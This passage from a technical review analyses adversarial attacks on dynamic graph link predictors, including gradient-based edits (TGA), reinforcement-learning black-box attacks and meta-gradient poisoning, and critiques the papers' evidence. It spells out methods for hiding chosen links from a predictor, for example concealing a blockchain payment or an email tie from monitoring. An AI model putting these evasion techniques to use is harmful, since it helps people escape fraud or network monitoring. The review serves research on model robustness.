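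Xu and colleagues edited up to 5% of the links in Cora, a citation network. This raised the classifier's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0%, while a greedy attack with the same budget raised it to 25.2%. Training the classifier on attacked graphs reduced its error under attack to 22.0%. Some defences certify that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), they cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets. Sharma and colleagues later applied the projection step from Xu and colleagues' attack to each snapshot separately.

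### Static link prediction since 2025

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, attacked a variational graph auto-encoder, which gives each node a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The attacker knows the model's general type but not its exact design, so it trains a model of the same type. After each round of training, the attack computes the loss on the target link and adds it to a running total. When training ends, it differentiates the total with respect to the adjacency matrix. This meta-gradient estimates how an edit would affect that loss over the whole course of training, and the attack makes the edits with the largest usable values until the budget runs out.

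Li and colleagues tried 20 target links in each setting, with budgets of 1% to 5% of all links. Their method made the model predict a false link in 90–100% of attempts but hid a real link in only 40–50%. The iterative gradient attack succeeded in 45–60% of attempts to add a false link and 25–35% of attempts to hide a real one. Each attempt counts for five percentage points, and their method hid only zero to three more of the 20 links than its closest rival. Random rewiring also hid 10–15% of the links, so not every success reflects a well-chosen edit.

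These budgets are large for an attack on one link. Cora has 5,429 links, so a 1% budget allows 54 edits, while the average node has about four links.

*IGA-LWP* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extended the iterative gradient attack to models that predict the strength of a link, such as the number of messages two people exchange. The attacker changes the weights of existing links instead of adding or deleting links. On messages between students at the University of California, Irvine, the attack reduced the correlation between predicted and true weights from 0.52 to −0.22, or to −0.12 when the attacker could change only links at one endpoint of the target link.

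Pu and colleagues added up all the messages between each pair of students, so the model had no information about when the students wrote them. Budi and Amagasa divided the messages from the same community into 13 snapshots. With snapshots, an attacker also has to decide when to make each edit.

### What follows from adding time

The larger choice follows directly from the definition of a dynamic network. An edit to a fixed graph specifies a pair of nodes, and an edit to a dynamic network specifies a pair and a snapshot. One of the email networks that Chen and colleagues attacked in 2019 has 151 employees, so each of them has 150 possible neighbours. The attacker can add the link to a neighbour if it is absent or delete it if it is present. The number of ways to make ten edits to one person's links in a single snapshot is

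$$\binom{150}{10}\approx 1.2\times10^{15}$$

With two snapshots, there are 300 possible edits instead of 150:

$$\binom{300}{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{18}$$

The second number is about 1,200 times the first. Each of ten edits to different neighbours can fall in either snapshot, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many sets. The rest of the increase comes from sets that edit the same neighbour in both snapshots. With ten snapshots, the number of sets is about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

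A gradient-based attack is less difficult than these numbers suggest. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the snapshots, so the attacker can rank 300 possible edits almost as easily as 150.

What an attacker knows when choosing edits depends on when the attacker acts. Someone who controls the stored records can wait until week 3 is over and then edit all three weeks. Ana has to act as the weeks pass, because she can't unsend an email, so she chooses her edits for week 1 before she knows who will write to whom in weeks 2 and 3. Sharma and colleagues call this the online setting. It is harder for attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy, because their loss compares the predictions with future links that nobody knows yet, whereas Ana knows whether she plans to write to Dev.

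Edits to a sequence of graphs can also come in a burst, which Sharma and colleagues object to. Ana's two edits pass Nettack's test because they leave week 3 with four links and the same list of link counts. But they double the number of links that changed since week 2, from two to four. A test designed for a fixed graph misses this because it doesn't compare one week with the next.

### What only experiments can settle

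Whether anyone would notice such a burst depends on the network and how its operator monitors it. Sharma and colleagues have in mind monitoring systems that count the differences between successive snapshots. Two extra changes stand out in a network of five people. In one test on links between Reddit communities, the attack by Budi and Amagasa placed 51% of its edits in a single snapshot. Their largest budget was 50 edits, so that snapshot received at most about 25, in a network that averages some 36,000 links per snapshot. A simple count of changes would be unlikely to reveal so few edits.

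The same link can also matter more in one snapshot than in another. For a trained EvolveGCN-O, this follows from the equations, because only the last snapshot affects the prediction. In the other models it depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to measure it. Chen and colleagues traced two versions of their attack on one target link in the company email network. The version that explored many combinations mostly edited early snapshots, and the greedy version mostly edited recent ones. They worked about equally well, so for that link, at least, the attacker had more than one good choice of snapshots to edit.

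Budi and Amagasa found that the pattern varies between networks. They weighted their attack towards early snapshots. On company emails, 49% of its edits fell in the early snapshots and 23% in the late ones. On Reddit, 17% were early and 70% late, even though the weighting's target was 69% early. The gradients on Reddit favoured late edits strongly enough to override the weighting.

Researchers disagree about whether edits lose their effect over time. According to *LoReTTA*, past edits quickly lose influence as new links arrive, which is one reason why attacks designed for fixed graphs work poorly on timed-edge streams. The paper states this as a premise and does not support it with a measurement there. Budi and Amagasa start from nearly the opposite idea, that early edits have more time to spread through later calculations. They do allow for fading, and weight snapshot t out of T by

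$$\alpha(t)=\frac{T-t}{T}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

They say the exponential represents the influence lost as information passes through successive steps. But an edit in snapshot t passes through T − t later steps, so the exponential should be e^{−λ(T−t)}, which favours late edits. In their formula, both factors favour early edits. With their λ of 0.1 and 13 snapshots, the first snapshot gets 36 times the weight of the twelfth. Correcting the exponential would reduce this to about four times.

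Their results give little support to the idea that early edits are generally more effective. The weighting strengthened the attack on EvolveGCN-O in the company network by up to 6.1 percentage points, but it slightly weakened the attack on GC-LSTM, where early edits have a clear way to affect the prediction.

The attack also generally became less successful when Chen and colleagues lengthened the history from two snapshots to four and kept the budget at ten edits, although on the Enron emails it did slightly better with three snapshots than with two. They suggested that the larger search space might be one reason, but extra options cannot hurt a perfect search. A likelier reason is that ten edits are a smaller part of a longer history. Chen and colleagues also report that the attack improved with a budget of 15.

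A more direct test of fading would make the same edit in each snapshot in turn and record how much the target's probability changes. Budi and Amagasa instead recorded where their attack placed its edits, which depends on the weighting as well as on each edit's effect.

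## The first attack on a dynamic link predictor, 2019

In November 2019, Chen and colleagues published the first attack on a dynamic link predictor, the time-aware gradient attack (TGA). It is a white-box evasion attack on DDNE, which processes a node's past links with two GRUs. The attacker has the trained model and edits the node's history until the model stops predicting one chosen link.

The paper has three versions, and the results changed a good deal between them. The 2019 version covers three networks. In April 2020 the group revised how TGA chooses its edits and switched to four email networks. Chen and colleagues published the journal version online in September 2021. It covers six networks and uses a slightly different DDNE.

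### Ranking the edits, then trying them

TGA starts from a loss that covers only the target link, where p is the probability that DDNE gives to a link between nodes i and j:

$$\mathcal L_t=-(1-p)^2$$

The loss falls as p falls, so the attacker wants to lower it. DDNE's training loss would be a poor guide, because it adds up the errors on every pair in the network. Differentiating the target-link loss with respect to node i's entry for node k in snapshot s gives

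$$g_s(i,k)=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial A_s(i,k)}=2(1-p)\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_s(i,k)}$$

g has one entry for each possible partner in each snapshot. A positive entry means the link raises the target's probability, so deleting it should help the attacker, while a negative entry means adding the link should help. The factor 2(1 − p) is the same for every entry, so ranking the edits by g is the same as ranking them by their effect on p.

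A gradient is the slope at the entry's current value, but an edit moves the entry all the way from 0 to 1 or back, so the slope can be a poor guide to the edit's effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the entry with the largest gradient is not always the best one to edit, and that even the sign can be wrong. Since 2020, TGA has therefore used the gradients only to shortlist entries. In each snapshot, it takes the m entries with the largest absolute gradients (m = 5 in the experiments), flips each in turn regardless of the gradient's sign, and runs DDNE on the edited history to get the new probability.

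To illustrate one step, suppose Ana wants to hide her week 4 link with Dev, DDNE gives that link a probability of 0.80, and m is 2.

| Snapshot | Entry | Gradient g | Edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Ana–Eva | −0.05 | add | 0.71 |
| Week 1 | Ana–Dev | +0.04 | add | 0.84 |
| Week 2 | Ana–Dev | +0.08 | delete | 0.66 |
| Week 2 | Ana–Ben | +0.06 | delete | 0.70 |
| Week 3 | Ana–Dev | +0.14 | delete | 0.62 |
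| Week 3 | Ana–Eva | −0.12 | add | 0.55 |

Ana–Dev in week 3 has the largest gradient. Dividing 0.14 by 2(1 − p) = 0.4 gives a slope of 0.35, so a straight-line estimate is that deleting the edge lowers the probability to 0.45. In the trial run, the probability falls only to 0.62. Adding Ana–Eva to week 3 has a smaller gradient but lowers the probability to 0.55, so the greedy version of TGA keeps that edit and drops the other five. One of the dropped edits, adding Ana–Dev to week 1, would have made the link more likely, but testing it took only one run of the model and didn't weaken the attack.

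TGA then recalculates the gradients on the edited history and makes a new shortlist. Suppose the best edit is now to delete Ana–Dev from week 3, which lowers the probability to 0.25. That is below the 0.5 threshold, so after two edits DDNE no longer predicts the link.

### Greedy search and traversal

The greedy version keeps one edited history after each round, while the traversal version keeps all of them. In the example, traversal would have six histories after the first round and 36 after the second, and would finally pick the one with the lowest probability. It can find edits that have little effect separately but a large effect together, which greedy search misses if it drops the first of them.

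With N snapshots and a budget of b edits, Chen and colleagues give these upper bounds on the number of times the attack must calculate and sort gradients:

$$\text{traversal: } m^{\,b-1}N^{\,b}\qquad\qquad\text{greedy: } bN$$

For m = 5, two snapshots and ten edits, the total is 5⁹ × 2¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹, for traversal and 20 for greedy search. The journal version's slightly different formulas give 10¹⁰ and 100.

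The full traversal seems too slow for anyone to have run. According to the journal version's timings, the greedy attack took 91 seconds to make ten edits for each of 100 links in one of the email networks, or 0.9 seconds per link for 20 gradient calculations. At that speed, two billion gradient calculations would take almost three years per link, and even a thousand times faster they would take about a day.

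Chen and colleagues left traversal out of their timing comparison because it takes too long unless it stops as soon as the link disappears. Stopping early saves a lot of work on links that disappear after three or four edits. It saves nothing on links that survive all ten edits, because the attack has to try every branch before it fails. In 2020, traversal failed on 23 of the 100 most likely links in the Linux mailing list network. The group also estimates that traversal with 20 edits would take "hours" per link, although its own formula gives 10²⁰ steps. The experiments probably used a partial traversal, and the paper doesn't describe what it skipped.

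The same pattern appears in one traced example, a link in the company email network. Seven greedy edits lowered the link's probability from 0.81 to 0.16, while seven traversal edits lowered it to 0.19. A complete traversal would do at least as well as greedy search, because the greedy path is one of its branches.

The choice between traversal and greedy search makes little difference in practice. In the 2020 experiments, traversal hid at most four more links per hundred than greedy search, and the group used the greedy version for most of its later tests.

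### Ten edits in four email networks

The four networks used in April 2020 cover 151 employees of a manufacturing company, 1,891 people in the emails leaked from the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) in 2016, 2,210 users of the Linux kernel mailing list, and 2,628 email addresses from the energy company Enron. DDNE received two past snapshots, and the attacker could make ten edits.

Chen and colleagues chose 100 target links in each network in three ways: the links that DDNE considered most likely, the links whose endpoints had the most links in total, and the links with the highest betweenness, which lie on many of the shortest paths through the network.

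They compared TGA with three simpler attacks. The random attack adds five links to the target node and deletes five. The common-neighbour attack adds five links between pairs with few common neighbours and deletes five between pairs with many. The third is the group's own fast gradient attack from 2018. The table gives attack success rates.

| Target links | Network | Random | Common neighbours | Fast gradient | TGA, greedy | TGA, traversal |
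|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Company | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DNC | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | Linux list | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| | Enron | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Highest degree | Company | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | DNC | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Linux list | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| | Enron | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
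| Highest betweenness | Company | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | DNC | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | Linux list | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| | Enron | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Random edits had almost no effect on the likeliest links, so DDNE was not fragile to just any change. TGA beat the fast gradient attack by 26 to 53 percentage points on these links, but by at most eight points, and sometimes zero, on the other two groups. The likeliest links generally take more edits to hide, which gives the fast gradient attack more chances to select a poor edit. Greedy TGA also needed fewer edits. For the likeliest links, it averaged 5.4 edits on the DNC network and 4.2 on Enron, compared with 8.5 and 8.7 for the fast gradient attack.

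Greedy TGA had its lowest success rate on high-degree links in three of the four networks, although Chen and colleagues write that the most likely links are the hardest to hide in most situations. On the Linux list, its success rate on high-degree links was only 38%. The best-connected person on that list had 718 links, and ten edits change very little in a history of that size.

### How much of the gain comes from time

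Chen and colleagues included the fast gradient attack to show the importance of temporal information, and they conclude that using this information significantly improves the attack. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because their version of the fast gradient attack uses the same gradients as TGA, taken over all the snapshots, so it already distinguishes an edit in week 1 from the same edit in week 3.

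TGA also draws its shortlist from each snapshot separately, so every snapshot contributes candidates. It tries ten edits per round before choosing one, whereas the fast gradient attack chooses without trying any. A fair test of the separate shortlists would compare TGA with an attack that pools the gradients from both snapshots, tries the edits with the ten largest, and keeps the best. None of the three versions includes such an attack.

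Comparing the paper's versions is a rough substitute. TGA tried only one edit per snapshot in the 2019 version and has tried five since 2020. The table compares TGA's success rates with those of the fast gradient attack, which the 2019 version calls the direct gradient attack.

| Version | Budget | Edits tried per snapshot | Company: fast gradient | Company: greedy TGA | Linux list: fast gradient | Linux list: greedy TGA |
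|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 8 | 1 | 24% | 26% | 64% | 66% |
| April 2020 | 10 | 5 | 68% | 100% | 47% | 73% |
| Journal, 2021 | 10 | 5 | 86% | 95% | 68% | 77% |

When TGA did little more than compare the best edit from each snapshot, it gained two points on each of these networks. With five trials per snapshot, it gained 9 to 32 points. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from trying more edits, but the evidence is weak because the versions also differ in their trained models and target links. The 2020 and 2021 figures are for the 100 most likely links.

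In the journal version, the gap on the DNC network also shrinks, from 0.54 against 0.93 to 0.83 against 0.91. This version adds a baseline, IG-JSMA, which uses integrated gradients to average the slope over the whole step from 0 to 1. This addresses the same weakness as TGA's trials. IG-JSMA reached 0.85 on the DNC network and came within nine points of greedy TGA on the most likely links in every network.

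The absolute figures changed as much as the gaps did. With the same budget and the same 151 people, greedy TGA needed an average of 2.7 edits to hide the most likely company links in 2020 and 7.3 in the journal version. One known change is that Chen and colleagues added a layer before DDNE's GRUs to compress the input, so that the model could handle larger networks. The number of edits needed to hide a link evidently depends a lot on the particular DDNE model, so any single figure from this paper is an unreliable estimate of how vulnerable such predictors are.

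### Longer histories and more distant targets

In the 2019 and 2020 versions, TGA generally did worse when DDNE received a longer history. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues instead report that TGA's success mostly rose as the history grew from two snapshots to four, which they attribute to more precise gradients. The average number of edits also rose. Their conclusion still includes the earlier finding that a longer history makes the predictor more robust. They found no discernible pattern for the other attacks.

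The design of the test may explain some of the confusion. DDNE always predicted the snapshot right after its history, so it predicted the third snapshot from a history of two and the fifth from a history of four. Changing the history length therefore also changed the target links and the network around them. Keeping the same target snapshot and dropping the oldest ones from the history would separate the two effects.

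In 2019 Chen and colleagues found that links further in the future were easier to hide. In 2020 they attacked predictions of each of the next three snapshots, each made from two snapshots of history. The success rates for the most likely links, from the nearest snapshot to the furthest, were 0.93, 0.96 and 0.96 on the DNC network and 0.83, 0.78 and 0.83 on Enron. Across all 12 combinations of network and target group, the success rate rose by an average of three percentage points from the nearest snapshot to the furthest. They report no significant trend in their results, but write in their conclusion that long-term prediction seems more vulnerable.

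The journal version contains the same contradiction. Success on the most likely links rose from 0.77 to 0.92 on the Linux list but fell from 0.88 to 0.55 on a new network of messages between Serbian Wikipedia users. The results section is more reliable here, since the conclusion seems to be left over from 2019.

### Only adding links

Each Enron snapshot covers three months, so deleting a link means erasing every email two people exchanged in that time, while adding one takes a single email. Chen and colleagues therefore tested greedy TGA with additions only. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with both additions and deletions, followed by the rate with additions only.

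| Target links | Company | DNC | Linux list | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.69 |
| Highest degree | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.86 → 0.20 |
| Highest betweenness | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.98 → 0.89 |

They describe the loss as slight, which fits most of the table but not the high-degree Enron links, where the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.20 and the average number of edits rose from 6.0 to 9.6 out of a possible ten. Even where the success rate held up, the attack sometimes needed more edits. On the company network, hiding the most likely links took an average of five added links, compared with 2.7 edits of either kind.

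On the Linux list, the restricted attack did better than the unrestricted one for all three groups. This is evidence that TGA does not find the best possible edits, although Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. An attacker who may add and delete links can always choose only to add them, so an optimal search would do at least as well with both options. Greedy search does worse here because the edit that looks best in one round can lead to worse results later.

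The journal version doesn't help settle how much deletions matter. Its additions-only table has the same numbers as the results for the traversal version with both additions and deletions, except that two groups are swapped. This is evidently a mistake, so only the 2020 figures are usable.

### Hiding a transaction on Ethereum

The group also tested TGA on transactions between 2,866 Ethereum addresses from February to June 2016, divided into five monthly snapshots. In the 2020 results, greedy TGA hid 81% of the target links with an average of 5.6 edits. In the journal version, it hid 94% with 8.0 edits. IG-JSMA also hid 94% but needed 8.6 edits, and the fast gradient attack hid 91%.

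Chen and colleagues point out that most links in this network connect ordinary users to mining pools, which pay their members for helping to run the blockchain. They consider these links uninteresting and say the ones worth hiding run between ordinary addresses. But they report a single success rate for all the target links, without saying how many ran between ordinary addresses.

Their plan for hiding a payment is to make other transfers first, which only adds links. But the description of the experiment doesn't rule out deletions, and nobody can simply delete a past payment from a public blockchain. The success rate for a user who can only send more money is therefore unknown, and the Enron result shows that it could be much lower.

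### Other predictors

In the 2020 and journal versions, Chen and colleagues attack only DDNE. In the 2019 version, they also tested whether the attack transfers by feeding the edits they had found with DDNE to three other predictors. Two of these, ctRBM and GTRBM, build on restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network. The third, dynAERNN, combines an LSTM with an autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it.

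The edits lost much of their effect on models other than DDNE. On the Linux list, greedy TGA hid 66% of links from DDNE, but 21% from ctRBM, 10% from GTRBM and 3% from dynAERNN. On a network of Facebook wall posts, it hid nearly all links from DDNE and 40–55% from the others. Random edits hid 60% of the Facebook links from DDNE and 19–24% from the other three, so they could account for some of TGA's success there. Still, TGA's edits transferred better than those of the simpler attacks in almost every case. The later versions omit these results but still describe DDNE's gradients as critical for attacking "different" prediction methods.

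In 2023, Sharma and colleagues independently tested the group's published code, adapting it to their own change-based budget and attacking DySAT, EvolveGCN-O and GC-LSTM. Greedy TGA was often the second-best attack, after their own, but in many cases it did no better than random edits. It did much worse than on DDNE, though the comparison was not entirely fair. Their adaptation tried only the top edit from each snapshot, as in 2019, and they stopped the search after 300 seconds per target.

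Everything so far assumes exact gradients. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues tested the attack with slightly wrong gradients by adding random noise to the gradients of some nodes. With noise on 10–20% of nodes, the success rate stayed fairly stable. With noise on more nodes, it fell on some networks, most sharply on a network of friendships on the photo-sharing site Flickr, where noise on 30% of nodes was enough to lower it. On the Linux list and Wikipedia networks, the success rate didn't change, but the attack needed more edits.

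This kind of noise is a mild handicap compared with having no gradients, and an outsider such as Ana would normally have none. Chen and colleagues say TGA's use is limited because the attacker must know every detail of the model.

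## Attacks that see only the model's predictions, 2020 to 2025

An attacker without gradients can still edit some links, query the model again, and favour the kinds of edit that made the predictions worse. Reinforcement learning automates this process. An agent, usually a neural network, repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) applied the method to fixed graphs, with an agent that learns which links to change using only the target model's predictions. In September 2020, Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack a dynamic link predictor.

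### Learning which links to swap

The attack targets a trained DyGCN, which applies graph convolution to each snapshot and passes the results through an LSTM. The agent's state summarises the input snapshots by the degree (number of links) of the most popular and most neglected nodes. Each action deletes one link among the popular nodes and adds one among the neglected nodes. In week 3 of the email example, Ana, Chloe and Dev have two links each, while Ben and Eva have one. One possible action deletes Chloe–Dev and adds Ben–Eva.

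This restriction leaves the agent far fewer pairs to explore than the 1.1 million in the vole network. It also assumes in advance which edits do damage, so the agent cannot discover whether another kind works better.

After an action, the attacker queries DyGCN with the edited history, compares the predicted graph with the true next one, and uses the drop in F1 as the reward. Ana's two edits lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.57, which would earn a reward of 0.18, but nobody can calculate this until week 4 is over and the true graph is known.

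Fan and colleagues train the agent with soft actor-critic, a general-purpose algorithm that uses two kinds of network. The actor turns the state into probabilities for the possible actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will bring. The actor learns to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_k+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k))\,\big]$$

where r_k is the reward at step k, s_k is the state and π is the policy. The entropy H is largest when the policy spreads its choices evenly, and α sets how much this counts. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying different edits instead of settling on the first one that works.

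Fan and colleagues tested the attack on three small networks and let it edit 2% of the links in each input graph. F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.832 on the first network (a relative drop of 12%), from 0.558 to 0.465 on the second (17%) and from 0.650 to 0.354 on the third (46%).

For these figures, Fan and colleagues cut 20 overlapping examples from 30 snapshots, with ten input snapshots each, and used only five for testing. Neighbouring examples share nine of their ten input snapshots, so the test examples overlap with one another and with the validation examples. The five results are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

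### Fewer queries, and a state that responds to edits

In *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (2024, published at AAAI in 2025), Li, Pang and Wang aim to make such attacks work with fewer queries. They write that Fan and colleagues' 2020 attack, which Binghui Wang also co-authored, needs millions of queries. Fan and colleagues don't state how many rounds of training they ran, so readers can't check that figure against their paper.

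The new attack gives the agent a richer state. It starts from a table F with one row of eight numbers per node:

$$F=\big[\,\text{four random numbers},\ \mathbf 1,\ \mathrm{bn}(\tilde A\mathbf 1),\ \mathrm{bn}(\tilde A^2\mathbf 1),\ \mathrm{bn}(\tilde A^3\mathbf 1)\,\big],\qquad X_t=\hat A_tF$$

Here Ã is the average of the original snapshots, **1** is a column of ones, and bn rescales a column. Ã**1** is each node's average degree, and higher powers of Ã bring in the degrees of nodes further away. The random numbers help tell nodes apart. Multiplying F by the edited snapshot Â_t gives each node the sum of its neighbours' rows of F. An LSTM then processes X_1 to X_10 in order, and its last hidden state is the agent's state.

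In the email example, the average degrees are 1.67 for Ana and Ben, 1.33 for Chloe and Eva, and 2 for Dev. Suppose the attacker replaces Ana–Dev with Ana–Eva in week 3. Ana still has two links, so her degree doesn't change. But the sum of her neighbours' average degrees falls from 3.67 to 3.00 (before rescaling), so the edit changes the new state.

The actor outputs a number between 0 and the number of nodes for each endpoint of the link to add and the link to delete. Training moves these numbers towards past actions that the critic scores more highly. But node numbers are only labels, so if edits involving nodes 10 and 200 both worked, the policy could move towards node 105, which may have nothing in common with either.

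Each action sets one node pair to 1 and another to 0 in all ten input snapshots, so it can make up to 20 edits. The agent therefore cannot choose which snapshots to edit.

Li and colleagues also simplify the critic. A critic normally estimates the immediate reward plus the rewards from later actions, but theirs estimates only the immediate change in F1. They reason that the order of edits doesn't affect the final graph. That is true, but an edit that does little alone may still make later edits more effective, and their critic's estimate leaves out that benefit. The greedy version of TGA has the same weakness.

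To save queries, one agent trains on ten sequences from the same network and stores what it learns from all of them in a shared buffer. The attacker may query the model 5,000 times per sequence, or 3,755 times on the smallest network. Each action uses one query and an attempt has at most 1,000 actions (751 on the smallest network), so the limit allows five full attempts per sequence. Because all ten sequences use the same model, its operator could receive 50,000 queries in total.

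### When random edits do better

Li and colleagues attacked three predictors on three networks. ASTGCN, built for traffic forecasting, uses attention over nodes and time. *Discrete-time Temporal Network Embedding via Implicit Hierarchical Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2021) introduced HTGN, a graph-recurrent network that places nodes in hyperbolic space, whose geometry suits hierarchies well.

The third predictor is DyGCN, a name shared by two models, and it is unclear which one Li and colleagues attacked. They cite the design by Manessi, Rozza and Manzo that Fan and colleagues attacked, but they describe a model that spreads changes through the graph to update the nodes' vectors, which matches the one from *DyGCN* (2021). The DyGCN results from the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

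The table gives F1 before and after each attack, and a lower F1 afterward means a more effective attack. "New, separate" is the new attack with a separate agent for each sequence, and "new, shared" is the full version.

| Predictor | Network | No attack | Random edits | 2020 attack | New, separate | New, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyGCN | Haggle | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.815 | 0.804 | 0.812 |
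| | Facebook | 0.975 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| | Internet routers | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.857 |
| ASTGCN | Haggle | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| | Facebook | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.901 |
| | Internet routers | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.802 |
| HTGN | Haggle | 0.975 | 0.808 | 0.960 | 0.831 | 0.742 |
| | Facebook | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
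| | Internet routers | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.765 |

Random edits beat the 2020 attack in six of the nine cases. On HTGN with the Haggle data, random edits lowered F1 by 0.167, compared with 0.015 for the trained agent. Fan and colleagues had compared their agent with two random baselines of their own, but they had set no query limit and had trained the agent on separate sequences. In the retest, the agent had to learn from at most 5,000 queries on the sequence under attack, which they hadn't designed it to do.

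The full version of the new attack beat random edits in all nine cases, by margins of 0.003 to 0.086 and an average of 0.037. It had little effect on some targets. For example, DyGCN on the Facebook data lost only 0.009. The version with separate agents did worse than random edits in four cases, although Li and colleagues count it among the best performers. The shared buffer therefore seems to matter a good deal.

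Every figure in the table is also a best case for the attacker, because Li and colleagues record the lowest F1 that an attack reached at any point in its attempts. They do the same for random edits. An attacker also needs the true next graph to know when F1 is lowest.

### Why the older agent stalled

Li and colleagues followed both agents on one Haggle sequence. The 2020 agent eventually kept choosing to add a link from node 0 to itself. The variances of the node numbers it chose for deletions also fell, from 8,032 and 4,890 to 39 and 84.

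Their explanation is that an action changes the degrees of at most four nodes, so the state, a ranking of degrees, barely changes. In the email example, replacing Chloe–Dev with Ben–Eva still leaves three people with two links and two with one. The buffer then fills with nearly identical states that carry large negative rewards, and the policy moves to extreme actions to avoid more such rewards.

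The negative rewards are puzzling because random edits generally lowered F1, so most early actions should have earned positive rewards. But the printed formula defines the reward as the new F1 minus the old one, which is negative whenever the attack succeeds. If the retest trained the 2020 agent to maximise that quantity, it would make sense for the agent to choose an edit with no effect, and a link from node 0 to itself may well be one. The new attack's results suggest that its code rewards reductions in F1, so the formula may be a mistake. Still, the collapse alone doesn't prove that the state was at fault.

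A better test compares the full attack, which uses the new state, with a version that keeps the shared buffer but uses the old state. The full attack did better in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, both on DyGCN, it was worse by less than 0.003.

Li and colleagues also cite the variance of the new agent's node choices, which stayed between 4,388 and 7,405, as a sign that the agent adapts to different states. But Haggle has 274 nodes, and an agent choosing among them uniformly at random would produce a similar variance, about 6,300. The F1 scores are more convincing. On this sequence, F1 was 0.724 under the new attack and 0.854 under the old one.

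### Networks that change at random

Li and colleagues made the dynamic sequences for two of their three networks, Facebook and the internet, by randomly deleting links, so these sequences don't record real changes. The Facebook source, *Social circles* from Stanford's SNAP collection, is a single fixed graph of friendships. Random deletion was unnecessary for the internet data, because SNAP offers 733 daily graphs from 1997 to 2000 in which nodes and links appear and disappear.

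Li and colleagues seem to have taken SNAP's largest daily graph of the internet network and removed 1,000 links at a time. All three edge totals in the paper divide exactly by 11, the number of graphs in a sequence, which suggests that they count the links in all 11 graphs. For the internet network, this gives 12,895 links per graph, exactly 1,000 fewer than the 13,895 in SNAP's graph.

If each graph lost its own random 1,000 links, the history contains no trend to learn, and the best forecast is every link that appeared in any of the ten input graphs. That rule would score an F1 of about 0.96, higher than any of the three neural networks achieved before the attack. Making the same edits in all ten snapshots of such a network is close to attacking a fixed graph.

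Haggle records real contacts over time between Bluetooth devices at a 2005 conference in Miami, according to Netzschleuder's *Haggle human proximity network (2005)*. Only 41 of the 274 devices recorded contacts, and the other 233 appear only because one of the 41 detected them. The data therefore cannot include a contact between two of those 233, and such pairs make up 72% of all possible pairs. An operator who knew how the data were collected could immediately reject most randomly added links.

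Li and colleagues also allow a large number of edits, because they calculate the limit from all possible pairs of nodes rather than from existing links.

### Needing to know the future

Both attacks calculate their reward from the true next graph, but they need it at different times. Fan and colleagues need it only for training, which can use old sequences whose next graph is already known. Their attacker can then apply the trained policy to a new sequence without knowing its next graph. This is plausible for someone who has records of the whole network and can submit edited versions of them to the model.

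Li and colleagues trained the agent on the same sequences that it attacks. The agent therefore needs to know the links being forecast, which a real attacker would learn only after the forecast was out of date. They also trained the target models on these sequences, so the tests don't show how well the attack works when a model forecasts graphs outside its training data.

Researchers define "black-box" differently. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) defines it as an attacker having no access to parameters, labels or predicted probabilities. In link prediction the labels are the future links, so neither Li and colleagues' attack nor Fan and colleagues' fully meets this definition. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* distinguishes attackers who can query the model on the samples under attack from those who can query it only on other samples. Li and colleagues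 assume the first kind of access, while Fan and colleagues' trained policy needs only the second, which is the harder setting.

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, note that future traffic is unknown when an attacker acts, and they reserve access to true labels for white-box attacks. They replace the true values with the model's own clean forecast plus a little random noise, and push the new forecast away from that. Their attack degraded forecasts by up to 67.8% with this substitute, compared with 68.65% with the true values.

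The same substitution might work for links. The predictors that Li and colleagues attacked had clean F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.99, so rewards based on their clean predictions would have been similar to rewards based on the true links. Those scores are probably inflated, though, by the overlap with the training data. A weaker predictor, such as the one with an F1 of 0.558 in Fan and colleagues' tests, would be wrong about many links, and the agent would then earn rewards for moving some wrong predictions towards the truth.

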